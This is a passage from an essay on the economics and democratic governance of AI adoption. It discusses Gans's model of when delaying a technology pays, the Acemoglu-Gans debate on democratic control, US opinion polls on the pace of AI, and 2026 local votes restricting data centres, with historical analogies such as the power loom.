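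Their case for delay depends heavily on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody is using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms appear only when people use a technology widely, so people can't learn about those harms by delaying it.

A simplified version of Gans's model shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology would bring in £10 billion in each of two periods. It has a one-in-five chance of being harmful, in which case it also does £40 billion of damage in each period of use. Using it without knowing whether it is harmful is therefore worth £2 billion a period on average. If people find out before the second period, they will then use it only if it is safe, unless it can no longer be withdrawn.

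| How people learn of the harm | Can they withdraw it? | Use it at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are enough | Yes | £10bn | £8bn |
| Tests are enough | No | £4bn | £8bn |
| Only through wide use | Yes | £10bn | £2bn |
| Only through wide use | No | £4bn | £2bn |

Waiting is better only if tests can reveal the harm and nobody can withdraw the technology. Waiting gives up the first period's £2 billion, but leaves a four-in-five chance of a safe £10 billion and no chance of being stuck with the damage. If people can learn only through wide use and can't withdraw the technology, a partial start is best. If, as Gans assumes, the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of the economy using the technology, the best share here is two-thirds, worth about £4.7 billion.

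The table makes technologies that people can withdraw look better than they are, because it leaves out harm that continues after use stops. Taking the lead out of petrol did not undo the damage to children who had already been exposed. Freon stays in the atmosphere for decades. A weaver who has sold the loom and left the valley does not recover if the mill closes. If the first period's harm kills everyone, there is no second period in which to correct it.

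It may also be too late to wait by the time people want to. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, contrast stem-cell research, which moved slowly enough for people to debate it before using it widely, with AI, which is already everywhere. They think strict rules now would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, and leave the malicious ones. That is a fair point about the models people already use, but an investor asked to fund a more powerful model can still choose to wait.

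### Democracy or experiment

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all imagine a single planner choosing for everyone, but in reality investors and companies choose, and other people bear much of the loss. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, Kasy (2022) describes Acemoglu's answer, which is that technical progress creates winners and losers, its direction depends on what people decide, and so only democratic control will make the results broadly beneficial.

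*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted online in October 2026, along with Gans's answers. Acemoglu argued that people can't say both that AI will transform work, politics and daily life and that experts should be left to run it. If a technology will shape a democratic society's future, he wrote, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide".

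He set out the arguments against his view fairly. They were that voters are too polarised to decide well, that AI is too complicated for most of them, that competition between companies and between the United States and China will keep development on a good path, and that the people who run the companies are decent enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing, and said that big decisions sometimes bring a divided country together. His own work with Lensman gives a reason to doubt the argument about competition, since firms that bear only part of the damage move too fast. The argument about complexity is stronger, but voters don't need to understand how a model works to say whether they want it to replace teachers.

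Gans was answering a different proposal of Acemoglu's, to confine AI to safe uses much as laboratories confine germs. Gans thinks this would leave experiments to a few people. Under such a rule, he says, most people would never have used AI and start-ups would have had no chance. He admits that he is biased because he has a start-up of his own. He also concedes that the staff of AI companies build their own preferences into their models and that users sometimes don't notice. But he would deal with the harms after they appear, as people have learned to do with one another's faults.

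Harm can be corrected later only if someone has the power and the will to do it. The handloom weavers' losses were obvious for thirty years, but Parliament, which most of them could not vote for, did almost nothing. Gans's approach is therefore safest in a country where the people who lose out can make the government act, and giving them that power is much of what Acemoglu is asking for.

Democratic control alone would not protect the losers, though. In the loom example, a million buyers would outvote a thousand weavers in a referendum, but contractualists would still say that the weavers had a reasonable objection. Future generations and foreigners could not vote, although future buyers have much to gain and workers abroad may have much to lose. Even if a vote gave the investors permission, the weavers might still be owed something.

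### What the public says and does

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writes that nobody voted for the attempt to build AI that can replace people, and that nobody would if they had the chance. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just said that his essays constantly return to the idea that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely thinks he can't consistently hold this view and go on building such AI.

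Polls give Lovely only partial support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Those who said too quickly included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, so Americans are less polarised on this subject than Acemoglu's opponents suppose. But people who think AI is developing too quickly do not necessarily want to stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, nearly as many to protecting workers, and about half to promoting innovation.

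The same AP-NORC survey shows why these wishes are hard to turn into policy. In it, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted one party and 21% trusted the other.

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters considered 41 local measures to restrict them in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them altogether.

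The votes were about data centres rather than AI itself. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among the voters' concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger about pollution. The towns were not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already object. A data centre that one town rejects may also go up in the next, just as a rival may fund the loom that one investor refuses. Still, Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres, so the opposition extends well beyond those towns. Unlike the weavers, the voters had the chance to refuse a loss that would fall on them.

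### Would voters have stopped the loom?

The obvious objection is that voters would have blocked the machines that made them rich. Yglesias says that blocking a machine can make the worker it threatens better off but cannot make a society richer. Voters do sometimes stop useful technology. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, and the country built a coal-fired one nearby. Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so the vote was probably a mistake.

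But voters do not seem to have usually behaved this way since most adults gained the vote. Tractors, dial telephones and computers displaced millions of workers in democracies, and voters seldom tried to ban them. The objection is also based only on machines that turned out well. Americans would have been right to vote against leaded petrol in 1924, and Chinese peasants would have been right to vote against the communes in 1958.

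The objection also assumes that people made worse off by a machine would vote to ban it. Some Luddites did want a ban, but the handloom weavers mostly petitioned for a legal minimum rate of pay, which would probably have brought the power loom into use sooner.
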